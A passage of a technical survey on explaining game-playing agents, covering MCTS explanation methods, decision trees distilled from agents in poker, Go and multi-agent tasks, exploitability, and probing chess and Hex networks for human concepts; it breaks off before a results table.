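In the chess example, a user would ask why the agent did not capture the pawn. The search tree contains the answer, but a summary could miss it. If one ordinary reply received 40 of the capture's first 76 visits, it would still be the most visited reply after the search found the mate. A summary by share of simulations would show Black mating about 24% of the time, although a competent opponent would do so every time. "Think about" is the best remedy, because the mating reply would soon dominate with more simulations. "Expect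 response" would also work, but only if the user had already spotted the queen sacrifice.

MCTS is efficient because it spends few simulations on moves that look weak, so its search tree holds little evidence about the moves it rejects. The system in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) checks for this problem. A language model sorts the user's question into a category, and the system determines whether the recorded search contains enough evidence to answer it. If not, the system expands the relevant part of the search tree. The language model then writes an answer from the visit counts, value estimates and risk information. The answer can still be wrong if the language model misreads those statistics.

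Baier and Kaisers presented their commands as work in progress and left user studies for later.

### Making the search tree smaller

Bustin and Goldman (2024), in *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, tried to shorten the record without losing its overall shape. Their planner resembles AlphaZero and drives a simulated car with seven possible actions, including mild and harsh braking and moving left or right. At every node they turn the visit counts into probabilities and calculate the entropy of the whole subtree below it:

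H(node) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ + Σⱼ pⱼ Hⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of visits that went to action j and Hⱼ is the entropy of the subtree below that action. In the chess example, the shares 0.125, 0.825 and 0.05 give 0.82 bits for the first sum. If the three subtrees had entropies of 4, 2 and 5 bits, the total would be 0.82 + 0.50 + 1.65 + 0.25 = 3.22 bits.

The value is low when the search concentrated on a few lines and high when it spread out. Bustin and Goldman suggest turning the number into sentences, so that the driver or engineer need not see it. For example, an explanation could be that the planner is more certain about its later choices after this action than after the others, or that the action keeps many possibilities open.

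To shrink the search tree, they remove whole branches while trying to keep as much of the entropy as possible. A setting controls how much entropy they will give up for a smaller tree. These are average results for one of their methods when the car had to merge from a ramp:

| Setting | Nodes removed | Entropy lost | Nodes removed below the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 95.8% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
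| Half | 65.6% | 33.7% | 95.2% |
| Quarter | 61.3% | 6.3% | 63.5% |

The quarter setting is the best compromise because it removes three-fifths of the search tree and loses little of its measured structure. The half setting removes hardly any more nodes overall, but it removes nearly all of the branch below the second choice, leaving almost nothing to explain why the planner rejected that action.

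Entropy is also an odd measure of what an explanation needs, because it depends on visits and not values. A short branch that shows a crash may add little entropy and still be the only reason for a decision. Bustin and Goldman measured how much the methods shrank the trees, so their results don't show whether people understand the smaller trees better.

### Extra statistics from the search

Many MCTS programs collect additional statistics to play better, and these can add detail to an explanation without requiring any knowledge of the game. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) built an agent that shows its explanations as text beside the board. It runs in Ludii, the game system that Soemers and colleagues used for their self-play trees.

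The MAST statistic is a move's average result over all simulations, whatever the position. NST is the average result of a short sequence of moves, such as an opponent's move followed by a particular reply. In one Breakthrough position, the agent chose a move with an estimated 87% chance of winning. Three other moves had much better MAST scores, but the chosen move had by far the best NST score. This suggests that the move is a very good reply to what the opponent has just played, though not an especially good move in general.

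The most useful addition for the refutation problem is score-bounded search, which records the best and worst results still possible below each node. When the two bounds meet, the search has proved the result. In a published Connect Four example that closely resembles the invented capture, a move had an average score of +0.20 after five visits, yet the search had proved that it loses. The bound corrects the misleading average, but the reader still needs to see the winning reply to understand why the move loses.

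Other explanations show how easily these statistics can mislead. One describes a position in Gomoku, a game of making five in a row, as balanced, with a 55% chance of winning. It also lists 89 moves as highly likely wins and describes one as 45 percentage points better than the move played, which would put its chance of winning at 100%. This is probably because the search had 221 moves to consider and tried many of them only a few times. One lucky simulation can then make a move look like a certain win, and a beginner would reasonably ask why the agent didn't play it.

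Kowalski and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept and illustrate it with six positions, without testing it on players.

### Mining the moves instead of the search

A different approach uses process mining, which reconstructs a workflow from event logs. Companies use it, for example, to trace the steps an order goes through before delivery. *Exploring Explainable Multi-player MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining* (2025) applied it to agents that combine MCTS with minimax, a search that examines every move to a fixed depth. In *M2-PALE*, Qian, Zhao and Miller (2026) added a language model to write the explanations.

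Their agent plays checkers with three pieces a side and uses a shallow minimax search inside its simulations. The researchers record 100 games for each colour. They log each game as if it were an order and each move as if it were a step in processing that order. Each entry gives the opponent's last move, the piece the agent moved, its direction and any captures. Three standard algorithms turn the log into diagrams of which steps follow which. GPT-5 receives the diagrams and explains why the agent recommends a move, why it rejected an alternative, and what it would do in possible future situations.

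Qian and colleagues assess the diagrams mainly by replay fitness, the share of the logged behaviour that a diagram can reproduce. They vary the number of simulations, the simulation depth and the minimax depth to see how these affect replay fitness.

The log's weakness is that it records only the moves the agent played, so this is another way of copying the third target in the chess example. A diagram may reveal a habit, such as answering a move on the right with one on the left, but it has no branch for a line that the search examined and rejected. The log also replaces exact squares with directions, so very different positions can look the same. When GPT-5 explains why the agent dismissed an alternative, it therefore has to infer the reason from what the agent usually did, and that inference can be wrong even when replay fitness is high.

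### What readers prefer

*Enabling MCTS explainability* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that translates a user's requirements into formal logic, checks the states and actions in the search against them, and reports the result in ordinary sentences. In a test with 82 people, participants significantly preferred these explanations to the alternatives. The logic check gives some protection against false statements, which participants' preference alone cannot provide.

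A smaller survey shows why that protection matters. In *Explainable Search*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) asked 22 people to rate explanations of MCTS moves in SameGame, a puzzle about clearing groups of coloured blocks. On a scale from 1 to 5, explanations based on search statistics averaged 2.47 for usefulness, while those based on the board, such as group size, averaged 3.79. Explanations that combined the two averaged 3.50, and some participants complained of too much information.

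The researchers also included a deceptive explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for the rejected one. It scored 3.45 for usefulness, well above the score for the honest statistics. The exact figure means little with so few participants and only one deceptive example, but the result is a good reason not to treat high ratings as evidence that readers understood the agent, or even noticed whether an explanation made sense.

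### Finding flaws in a strategy-game planner

Performance on a task is a better test. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) asked whether experts could find an agent's mistakes by inspecting its search trees. The agent played Tug of War, a game the researchers built in StarCraft 2. Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march along two lanes to attack the other side's bases.

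The agent learned a value function through self-play, and a separate network learned to predict the next state. Before each decision, the agent considered 20 of its own actions against 10 of the opponent's, then 5 against 3 at the next step, which produced up to 3,000 final positions. The interface first showed only the line of play that the agent rated best for both sides, with pictures of the predicted states, and users could open other branches.

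Three of the system's developers and two of its main designers used the interface together for about four hours. They chose 13 games that the agent had lost and concentrated on moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply, or where that chance varied widely between actions. They found several clear errors:

- The agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules make impossible.
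- It predicted enemy soldiers of a type that the enemy had no building to produce.
- It predicted different numbers of soldiers in a lane where neither player had changed anything.
- It continued planning after a predicted state in which it had already lost, and gave the resulting line some chance of success.

The first error was easy to describe, so the team wrote a script to look for it elsewhere. In four of six lost games, at the decision point just before the loss, the agent had expected a base to regain health.

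A surrogate tree copied from this agent's actions would have been nearly useless for finding these errors, because it could have reproduced a bad purchase but not the impossible prediction behind it. Finding such errors is the clearest practical benefit of working from the search record.

The study was limited, though. The five people knew the system well because they had built it, and no second group searched for errors without the interface. Most of the errors came from the learned model of the game. AlphaZero is given the exact rules, so its predicted positions are always possible, and an inspector would have to find errors of evaluation, which are much harder to recognise without being a stronger player than the program. The agent in Tug of War also searched only two steps ahead, over states that people could read.

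### Teaching curling from a single decision

Silva, Bowling and Lelis (2021), in *Teaching People by Justifying Tree Search Decisions*, used a decision tree to explain one decision at a time in curling. (Cleyton Silva is not the Silva who converted soft trees into ordinary ones.) Curling players slide rocks along the ice and score for those closest to the centre of a target. Even an expert's shot often goes slightly wrong, so a planner has to consider likely errors as well as the intended result.

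The planner was KR-UCT, a relative of MCTS for games with continuous actions and imprecise execution. The method for justifying its shots works as follows:

1. Take the shot that the planner chose and its intended outcome.
2. Sample 10,000 slightly different versions of the shot, using the simulator's model of human error.
3. Describe every outcome by yes-or-no features from curling manuals, such as whether a guard (a rock in front of the target) covers the new rock. Estimate the player's chance of winning by simulating the rest of the game.
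4. Split the outcomes by the feature that gives the smallest sum of variances in the two groups.
5. From the group without the intended outcome, show the user the case that shares the most other features with it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 inside the group that contains the intended outcome, until no feature separates the remaining cases.

Steps 4 to 6 resemble growing a regression tree, but the program follows only the path to the intended outcome. The user never sees the tree. For one shot, the user sees that the player has a 63% chance of winning, followed by pictures of similar shots with lower chances. If the rock doesn't line up with the player's guard, the chance falls by 5%.

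The researchers randomly assigned 122 people, most with little or no curling experience, to three groups. All saw the same recommended shot. One group also received the justification above, and a second received a version deliberately built from the least informative features. Everyone then judged pairs of shots in four new positions.

| Group | Strategy score, out of 4 | Written reasons that mention protecting rocks |
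|---|---|---|
| Shot with justification | 2.83 | 73.1% |
| Shot with uninformative features | 1.61 | 25.0% |
| Shot alone | 1.68 | 37.7% |

This is much stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new positions, and the second group's results show that extra text was not enough to help. Showing the shot alone also produced poor results, so people may not learn strategy from a list of an agent's moves.

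However, the lesson was narrow. All four test positions offered a chance to hide a rock behind another or use it as cover, which was also the main idea in the training example. Silva and colleagues did not test whether participants could apply this idea in less similar positions or predict KR-UCT's other shots.

The justification also uses newly sampled shots and a fixed playing policy to estimate winning chances, rather than reproducing the planner's own search. It is better evidence about curling than about how KR-UCT reached its decision. Every outcome shown is only one step ahead, as Baier and Kaisers observed of an earlier version. Participants saw that an exposed rock lowered the chance of winning, but had to work out for themselves how the opponent would exploit it.

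## Trees for agents that face other agents, 2022 to 2026

An opponent, unlike the physics in a pole-balancing task, can adapt to a decision tree by steering the game towards positions where the tree makes mistakes. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the usual single-agent framework treats every other agent as a fixed part of the environment. A return measured against fixed opponents predicts a tree's later results only if its later opponents behave like the ones in the test. Such tests can even reward brittle agents, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns, because an agent can exploit one opponent's quirks and still be easy to beat.

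### Exploitability

Exploitability measures the worst case instead. Take a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let v(π, σ) be the expected result for a player who uses policy π against an opponent who uses σ, and let v* be the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. Then

exploitability(π) = v* − min_σ v(π, σ),

where the minimum runs over every policy the opponent could use.

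In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the game's value is 0. A teacher that plays each move a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent, so its exploitability is 0. A single round has only one state, so a tree that copies this teacher with one action per leaf always reaches the same leaf and plays the same move, say rock. An opponent who plays paper then wins every time, so the tree's exploitability is 1, the highest possible.

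The usual tests would miss this. Against its teacher, the always-rock tree wins, draws and loses equally often, so it earns the same return as the teacher. VIPER's weights don't help either, because all three moves have a Q-value of 0 against the teacher's policy. The state therefore gets a weight of 0, as if the choice didn't matter.

The obvious fix is to store probabilities in the leaf. A single leaf that assigns each move a probability of one third copies the teacher perfectly, but the reader then gets probabilities instead of a recommended move.

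### Why a poker tree has to bluff

Randomising matters when players move simultaneously or have hidden information. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) argues that the randomness in hidden-information games serves a purpose and is not noise around a single correct decision.

A small poker game from *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) illustrates that job. Each player puts 50 cents into the pot. Player 1 is equally likely to hold the best card or the worst, and player 2 always holds a card ranked between the two. Player 1 can bet up to 3 dollars, and player 2 then calls or folds. Player 1's optimal policy is to bet 3 dollars every time with the best card and three-quarters of the time with the worst.

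Those bluffs make calling and folding equally good for player 2, and player 1 earns 37.5 cents a hand on average. A tree with one action for each card can't earn that against a good opponent. If the tree always bluffs, player 2 always calls, and the wins and losses cancel out. If it never bluffs, player 2 folds to every bet, and the average is again zero. A regression leaf would be no better, because fitting it to the optimal bets for the worst card would make it predict their average, 2.25 dollars. The optimal policy never bets that amount, so the bet would reveal the card.

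Ganzfried and Yusuf solved 100,000 games with different odds for the cards and trained trees on 64,000 of them. Some trees gave the probabilities of all 31 bet sizes for all ten cards at once, while others did so for a single card. The single-card trees copied the solutions more accurately. Ganzfried and Yusuf did not measure exploitability, but they expected the all-card trees to be less exploitable, because an opponent can infer a player's card when the bets for weak and strong cards aren't coordinated.

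Their most readable tree had a depth of 4 and predicted a single bet size. They drew two rules from it:

- With a hand that beats between 20% and 80% of the opponent's possible hands, bet nothing or almost nothing.
- With a hand that beats 95% of them, bet everything, provided that at least a tenth of the opponent's possible hands are strong.

A person could use both rules while playing, but neither covers bluffing with a weak hand. In the small game, player 1's whole profit depends on such bluffs.

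### Chess, Go and trained adversaries

Chess and Go players see the whole board and take turns, so in every position at least one move is best against perfect play. An optimal policy therefore never needs to randomise, and a tree with one move per leaf loses nothing by being deterministic, though it may still choose the wrong moves.

Exploitability is a crude measure in these games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) observe that a strong chess program with one losing line scores the same as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both. They suggest measuring how hard it is to learn to beat a policy. Freezing one player's policy turns the game into a single-agent task, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train an opponent against it. The opponent's gain is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, because a better opponent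 might gain more.

A policy can also be impossible to exploit and still play poorly against weak opponents. The random rock-paper-scissors player only breaks even against an opponent that always plays rock, and some of the trees from self-play had a similar fault.

Go provides strong evidence that ordinary play doesn't cover every state that matters. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against KataGo, a superhuman program that learns by self-play and searches before it moves. The adversaries won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into blunders, without playing Go well themselves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. One defended version never lost to the original adversary, but lost 92% of its games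 to that adversary once it had trained against the defended version. Most of the reliable attacks used ring-shaped groups of stones, which amateurs easily learn to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions.

KataGo remains extremely hard to beat by normal means. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it 2–1 in July 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). A tree copied from KataGo's self-play could match it in nearly every recorded position yet contain no test for the ring-shaped groups that can make KataGo lose.

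### Growing a team's trees together

Teammates cause a different problem, because each agent's tree has to cope with the other trees' mistakes. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) begins with IVIPER, a simple extension of VIPER that runs it separately for each agent. Each tree learns while the other agents still use their neural networks, so it learns to work with skilled partners but then has to play alongside other small trees.

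In one of their tasks, two defenders guard two targets, only one of which is real. An adversary tries to reach the real target without knowing which it is, so the defenders should split up and cover both. IVIPER's trees for the two defenders mostly tested positions relative to the real target. A tree with few tests can reasonably focus on the real target if a capable partner covers the other one, but here both trees focused on the real target.

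MAVIPER trains the whole team together. Each round works as follows:

1. Let all the current trees play together, and record each state with the actions that the networks would take there.
2. Draw a training set for each agent, favouring critical states.
3. Before adding a level to an agent's tree, predict what every teammate's finished tree would do in each recorded state. The trees are still incomplete, so temporary trees trained on the data at the relevant nodes supply the predictions.
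4. Discard the states where too few predictions match the networks' actions, then choose the new splits from the remaining data.
5. Move to the next agent, and continue until every tree reaches the maximum depth.

With three agents, a state is kept only if at least two of the three predictions are right. The reasoning is that one agent's correct action achieves little if its partners go wrong, so the tree shouldn't use splits on such states. Dropping them could be a weakness against an opponent, who would want to bring about the states that the team handles badly. Still, the defenders did worse when Milani and colleagues removed the prediction step, so it helped overall in that task.

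The weights also change. For a fully cooperative team, agent i's weight in state x is

w_i(x) = average over a₋ᵢ of [ Q_i(x, a*_i, a₋ᵢ) − min_a Q_i(x, a, a₋ᵢ) ],

where a*_i is the teacher's action for agent i and a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. Suppose a partner can go left or right. The agent's worst action costs 1.0 if the partner goes left and 0.2 if the partner goes right, and the partner's network would go right. IVIPER gives the state a weight of 0.2, because it assumes that the partner will act like the network. MAVIPER averages the two cases and gives it 0.6. If there is an opposing team, the average runs over the opponents' actions instead.

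The next table gives results for defenders with trees of depth 4. The middle column shows their average success against five kinds of adversary. "Plain copy" is a tree trained only on the teacher's recorded actions, and "fitted Q" is a tree that learns Q-values without a teacher.

| Defenders | Covered both targets | Network adversary reached the real target |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 89% | 62% |
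| MAVIPER | 77% | 71% |
| IVIPER | 33% | 77% |
| Plain copy | 24% | 77% |
| Fitted Q | under 1% | 58% |

MAVIPER's defenders covered both targets more than twice as often as IVIPER's, but they kept the adversary from the real target only slightly more often. The defenders count as successful if they cover both targets at the same moment at least once, and the adversary may still reach the real one at another time. The fitted Q defenders hardly ever succeeded, yet the adversary did worst against them, perhaps because their movements revealed less about which target was real.

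The choice of opponent also affects how safe the defenders appear. Against MAVIPER's defenders, adversaries controlled by trees reached the real target in at most 42% of episodes, while the network adversary reached it in 71%. Testing the defenders only against trees would have made them look much safer than they were.

To test exploitability, Milani and colleagues froze one side's trees, trained a new network to beat them, and measured how much better it did than the opponent it replaced. MAVIPER's defenders were the least exploitable at all three depths. For the adversary, which has no partners to coordinate with, the plain copy did best. The baseline for this measure is the existing opponent's result rather than the value of the game, so a tree that already loses badly can look robust because a new opponent has little room to improve.

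Later results weaken the case for growing trees together. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on simulated traffic lights, where MAVIPER produced the longest queues. Their own method, HYDRAVIPER, grows each tree separately but trains the whole team on the same critical states, which it finds from the team's average Q-values.

| Method | Queue length, Cologne (3 junctions) | Queue length, Ingolstadt (7 junctions) |
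|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 18.9 | 23.0 |
| IVIPER | 22.1 | 21.5 |
| MAVIPER | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| HYDRAVIPER | 16.7 | 19.8 |

The gap between IVIPER and MAVIPER is within the margin of error in both cities. On a navigation task, HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER's score in about three and a half minutes, while MAVIPER took nearly six hours. Agreeing on which states matter may therefore be enough for coordination, although Chen and colleagues also changed how the method collects data and selects the final trees.

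### Checking drones that exchange messages

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) extracts trees mainly so that a computer can check them. The agents are simulated drones that search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets. Each drone can broadcast one of 128 messages, whose meanings emerged during training.

At depth 15, each drone's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes and a fidelity of 97.9%. Increasing the depth to 20 raises the size to about 4,200 nodes but the fidelity only to 98.3%. The choice of features affects fidelity much more, since depth-15 trees that use the drones' raw observations reach only 78.2%.

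PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in random processes, then checked 18 properties of a five-drone team. The team met the thresholds for 16 of them, including all five safety properties. For example, the calculated chance of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The two thresholds it missed were for capturing all three targets within 200 steps, which had a probability of 43.8% against a required 50%, and for dividing up roles.

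These results are weaker than the proof that a tree never loses at toy Pong. PRISM examined the drones in pairs for the collision check and replaced the rest of the team with statistical models based on recorded runs. As with Pong, the results apply only to the trees, not to the networks. If a tree disagrees with its network in a share ε of states over H steps, the study's worst-case bound is

P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + Hε.

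For collisions, this gives a bound of 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a collision rate below 1%, the tree would have to disagree with the network in no more than about 0.0035% of states.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks for 10,000 episodes. The collision rate was 0.2%, and the two other safety figures they compared were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees'. This is good evidence that the networks are safe under the tested conditions, but obtaining it did not require any trees.

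About 68% of the disagreements occurred in crowded states, where a drone had at least three neighbours in range, and only 7% occurred close to a collision. This is reassuring when cooperative drones start from random positions, but a hostile drone might create crowds deliberately. Farooq and Iqbal list adversarial starting positions among the cases their results don't cover.

Like VIPER's largest trees, these are too big to explain a policy and can only be used to check it. Farooq and Iqbal call the full trees "verifiable artifacts" and suggest that auditors extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to leaves where collisions are likely. An engineer could see from one of these subtrees which conditions precede a collision, though the study did not try them on readers. Some tests would be obscure in a tree of any size. For example, knowing that a drone turned left because its neighbour sent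 message 37 explains little unless someone has worked out what message 37 means.

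## Finding the features that a board-game tree should test, 2021 to 2026

The tests in a board-game tree can be as obscure as message 37. A reader can learn something from "is the king in check?" but nothing from "is number 212 in layer 12 above 0.4?", even if both predict the agent's move equally well. Shapiro's attributes came from chess experts, and the trees from self-play tested local patterns around a move. More recent work takes its tests from the vocabulary of human players, from programs that generate features, or from the trained network itself.

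### Human concepts

In *General Board Game Concepts*, Piette, Stephenson and colleagues (2021) catalogued 428 concepts for Ludii, the game system used for the trees from self-play, and suggested using them to explain agents in terms that players know. Many of the concepts describe a whole game, such as whether it uses dice or a board of hexagons. These are no use in a tree for a single game, because their values never change. Concepts attached to a move, such as a capture made by hopping over a piece, would work better, but the catalogue covers rules, equipment and statistics much more than strategy.

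Chess has a richer strategic vocabulary, and McGrath and colleagues used it to probe AlphaZero's network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, including king safety and mobility, and the researchers wrote another 116. For a graded concept, the probe is

prediction = w · z + b,

where z holds a layer's outputs and w the learned weights. A penalty pushes most weights to zero, so that the probe cannot do much computing of its own. Each probe learned from 100,000 positions, and its score on 30,000 others was

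r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always predicting the mean).

The researchers also trained probes on the raw board. Without that comparison, a high score could just mean that the concept was easy to read from the input.

From 64,000 training steps onwards, the probes predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. They also predicted whether the opponent threatened mate, more accurately in later layers. The network therefore seems to compute at least one move ahead. The probes' accuracy stayed close to zero throughout for a few concepts, many of them about pawns.

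The probe's largest errors included 12 positions where its estimate of the Stockfish score was far too favourable to White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, while AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for them already, so "Stockfish's score" only approximately describes what the network computes.

### Encoding a concept is not using it

McGrath and colleagues warned that a network may not rely on a concept that a probe can detect in it. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the concept, rather than the concept itself. These possibilities are difficult to test by changing the position, because changing one chess concept often changes others. For example, if a queen is pinned against its own king, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check.

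In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) therefore combined probes with tests of behaviour. They studied an AlphaZero agent for 9 × 9 Hex, using nine patterns that human players learn. One was the bridge, where a player can answer an intrusion by taking the other empty cell. For each useful pattern, they built 100 boards on which the agent had to play the right reply or lose.

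By the end of training, the agent could use all the useful patterns to win. It did worse with "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whichever player fills them, and still wasted moves on them in a quarter of the tests. These moves don't change the result if the game is already decided, so training does little to discourage them. A tree that copied them might need extra tests to predict choices with no strategic purpose.

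The agent's behaviour began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The search found the patterns first and overrode the network's prior, and the network learned to encode them later. Midway through training, a test for bridges would therefore probably help a tree that copies the search's visit counts more than one that copies the network's prior.

Passing a behavioural test isn't conclusive either. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass all the tests of useful patterns by following one rule, "interrupt the chain that is about to win". They also did not test whether altering the network's encoding of a pattern would change the move it plays.

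In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) compared how well probes detect a concept with how important the concept is to the model, and found only a moderate correlation. Probes can even score well on an untrained network, because much of the input may pass through it in recognisable form. Someone who chose a tree's tests by probe accuracy alone could easily include concepts that hardly affect the agent's play.

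Changing the network's internal numbers gives stronger evidence. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, found a direction v in AlphaZero's activations for each of several strategic themes. They then replaced the activations z with

(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v,

where α and β set the size of the push. Each theme had 100 puzzles whose solutions apply it. With suitable settings, the push made the network choose a correct move more often, and directions that detected their theme more reliably produced larger gains. These directions therefore influence the network's moves, although the experiment doesn't show how much they matter in ordinary games.

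Human concepts may also be easier to find in some layers than in others. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their best probes detected well-defined concepts with about 80% to 85% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50% to 65% by layer 15. They conclude that the network's representations of chess become less like human concepts in later layers.

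That conclusion goes further than the evidence. McGrath and colleagues saw similar drops for threats and material in AlphaZero. They pointed out that a network may use a concept in an early layer and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The accuracy of their best method fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, and they infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. But they had trained the probes on standard chess, so the probes themselves may have failed to transfer to Chess960.

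A tree that rates moves needs tests about moves, so a concept that describes a position must be converted before the tree can use it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes subtracting the concept's value before the move from its value afterwards. Averaging these changes, weighted by a layer's move probabilities, shows which concepts that layer's preferred moves tend to raise. If a layer gives a probability of 0.8 to a move that raises king safety by 0.5 and 0.2 to one that lowers it by 0.1, the average is 0.38. A tree could use the individual changes in tests such as "does this move raise king safety by at least 0.3?"

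### Evolving small programs

Human concepts may leave out features that matter to an agent, and many games have no established vocabulary for describing positions. Eberhardinger and colleagues had a computer write the tests instead. Each test is a small program that compares squares of the board with each other or with a type of piece and is active when they match.

The programs came from genetic programming, which repeatedly changes or combines the better programs in a population at random. A program's fitness was the share of recorded positions in which it was active, minus a penalty for length. Every 50 generations, the method saved the fittest program and gave any later copy of it a fitness of zero, which pushed the search towards different programs. An ordinary tree learner then built a decision tree that used the saved programs to predict the agent's moves. The researchers discarded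 every program the tree did not use and grew the tree again.

The agents were minimax players that always chose the same move in the same position. In tic-tac-toe, 100 games against a random opponent produced 319 decisions. Evolution produced 1,000 programs, and the tree used only 21 of them.

One path in this tree is easy to follow. The first test shows that the agent has a piece in a corner. The second shows that the next square along the edge is neither empty nor the opponent's, so it must also be the agent's. The third shows that the last square in that line is empty, and the agent plays there to win. Other tests are less natural, such as one that checks whether a certain square is empty and, if it isn't, whether another one is.

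For Connect 4, the researchers recorded 439 decisions from games between minimax players with different search depths. The tree needed 379 of 2,000 programs, and both it and its individual paths were too large to understand. The tree may have been close to memorising the games, since it used almost as many programs as there were decisions.

Eberhardinger and colleagues identify three causes:

- Fitness depended on how often a program was active, with no reward for examining more squares. Many of the important programs looked at only one or two. This was enough for tic-tac-toe, but Connect 4 has 69 possible winning lines of four squares.
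- The programming language had no higher-level operations, such as counting pieces.
- It also left out the rules of the game, so evolution had no ready-made notion of a winning line.

The fitness measure also ignores the agent's moves. A program that compares a square with itself is always active and gets the highest score, although it gives no information about the position. The tree learner removes such programs afterwards, but it cannot add a useful feature that evolution never rewarded. The programs also refer to fixed squares, so evolution has to rediscover a pattern found in one corner in each of the others.

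### Chess tactics as logical rules

Logical rules avoid this repetition by using variables for pieces and squares. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) started from rules that PAL, a 1992 program, had learned by inductive logic programming. This method takes background facts, positive examples and negative examples, and looks for a rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A rule can then define a fork as a piece moving to a square from which it attacks both the king and another piece, wherever they stand.

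Krishnan and Martens adapted seven such rules so that each suggests moves when it matches a position. Much of this work was manual, despite the paper's title. PAL had needed a person to label the examples it generated, and Krishnan and Martens translated the finished rules into Python by hand.

They tested the rules on 325,830 positions from amateur games. For each move a rule suggested, they measured how much lower an engine rated it than the engine's own choice. In each position the rule matched, they summed these differences over at most three suggestions, giving later ones less weight. The rule's divergence is the average of these sums. They used two engines, Stockfish 14 and a version of Maia that imitates human players at roughly beginner level. Both looked only one ply ahead.

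| Rule | Share of positions matched | Divergence from Stockfish | Divergence from Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten a piece | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Pin | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

All seven rules were worse than choosing moves at random when evaluated with Stockfish, but five were better than random when evaluated with Maia. Krishnan and Martens therefore conclude that the rules play like a beginner.

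The comparison with random moves is not quite fair, because the random player's average covers every position, while the rule for checks is measured only on positions where a check is possible. A mistake may count for more in those positions, especially as the researchers scored any forced mate as an arbitrary large number.

The results still point to a problem with the rule for forks, which matches any move that creates a fork, even if the opponent can capture the forking piece. A rule with a familiar name may be easy to read but still give bad advice when used alone. A tree could use such a rule as one test among several, followed by a check that the piece is safe.

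### Motifs written by language models

Language models can write tests that draw on many more chess ideas. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, October 2026) presents a method called BinProp. In this paper, a motif is a Python function that returns true or false for a board, which is the form a decision tree needs.

The method first builds a general collection of motifs from 200,000 chess positions. In half of them the player to move is clearly ahead, and in the other half clearly behind. A language model proposes a motif, and the program calculates

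Δ = (share of winning positions where it is true) − (share of losing positions where it is true).

"The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. The program keeps a motif if its Δ exceeds one percentage point, unless the motif overlaps heavily with another whose Δ is at least as large. The model receives feedback on its failures and tries again, for 100 rounds.

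To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp compares positions several moves later. Stockfish plays out multiple continuations after each move. BinProp then looks for motifs that tend to be true after the better move and false after the worse one, and ranks them by how well they fit this pattern, multiplied by Δ. A language model puts the highest-ranked motifs into words.

The tests apply to positions that a search has reached, which partly answers the objection that a static tree omits the future. But a tree built from these tests would need the engine to run first.

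#### Measuring whether a motif generalises

A motif can separate two small groups of boards by accident. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" did so but did little to explain why one side was better. Press and Golubev therefore test each motif on eight new positions after the better move, eight after the worse one, and eight where the better move was followed by a mistake that lost the advantage. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups, so a motif that is true of every board scores zero.

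They compared BinProp with asking the same language model directly for motifs that explain the difference. These are average scores on 100 starting positions in each game, for four of the eight models:

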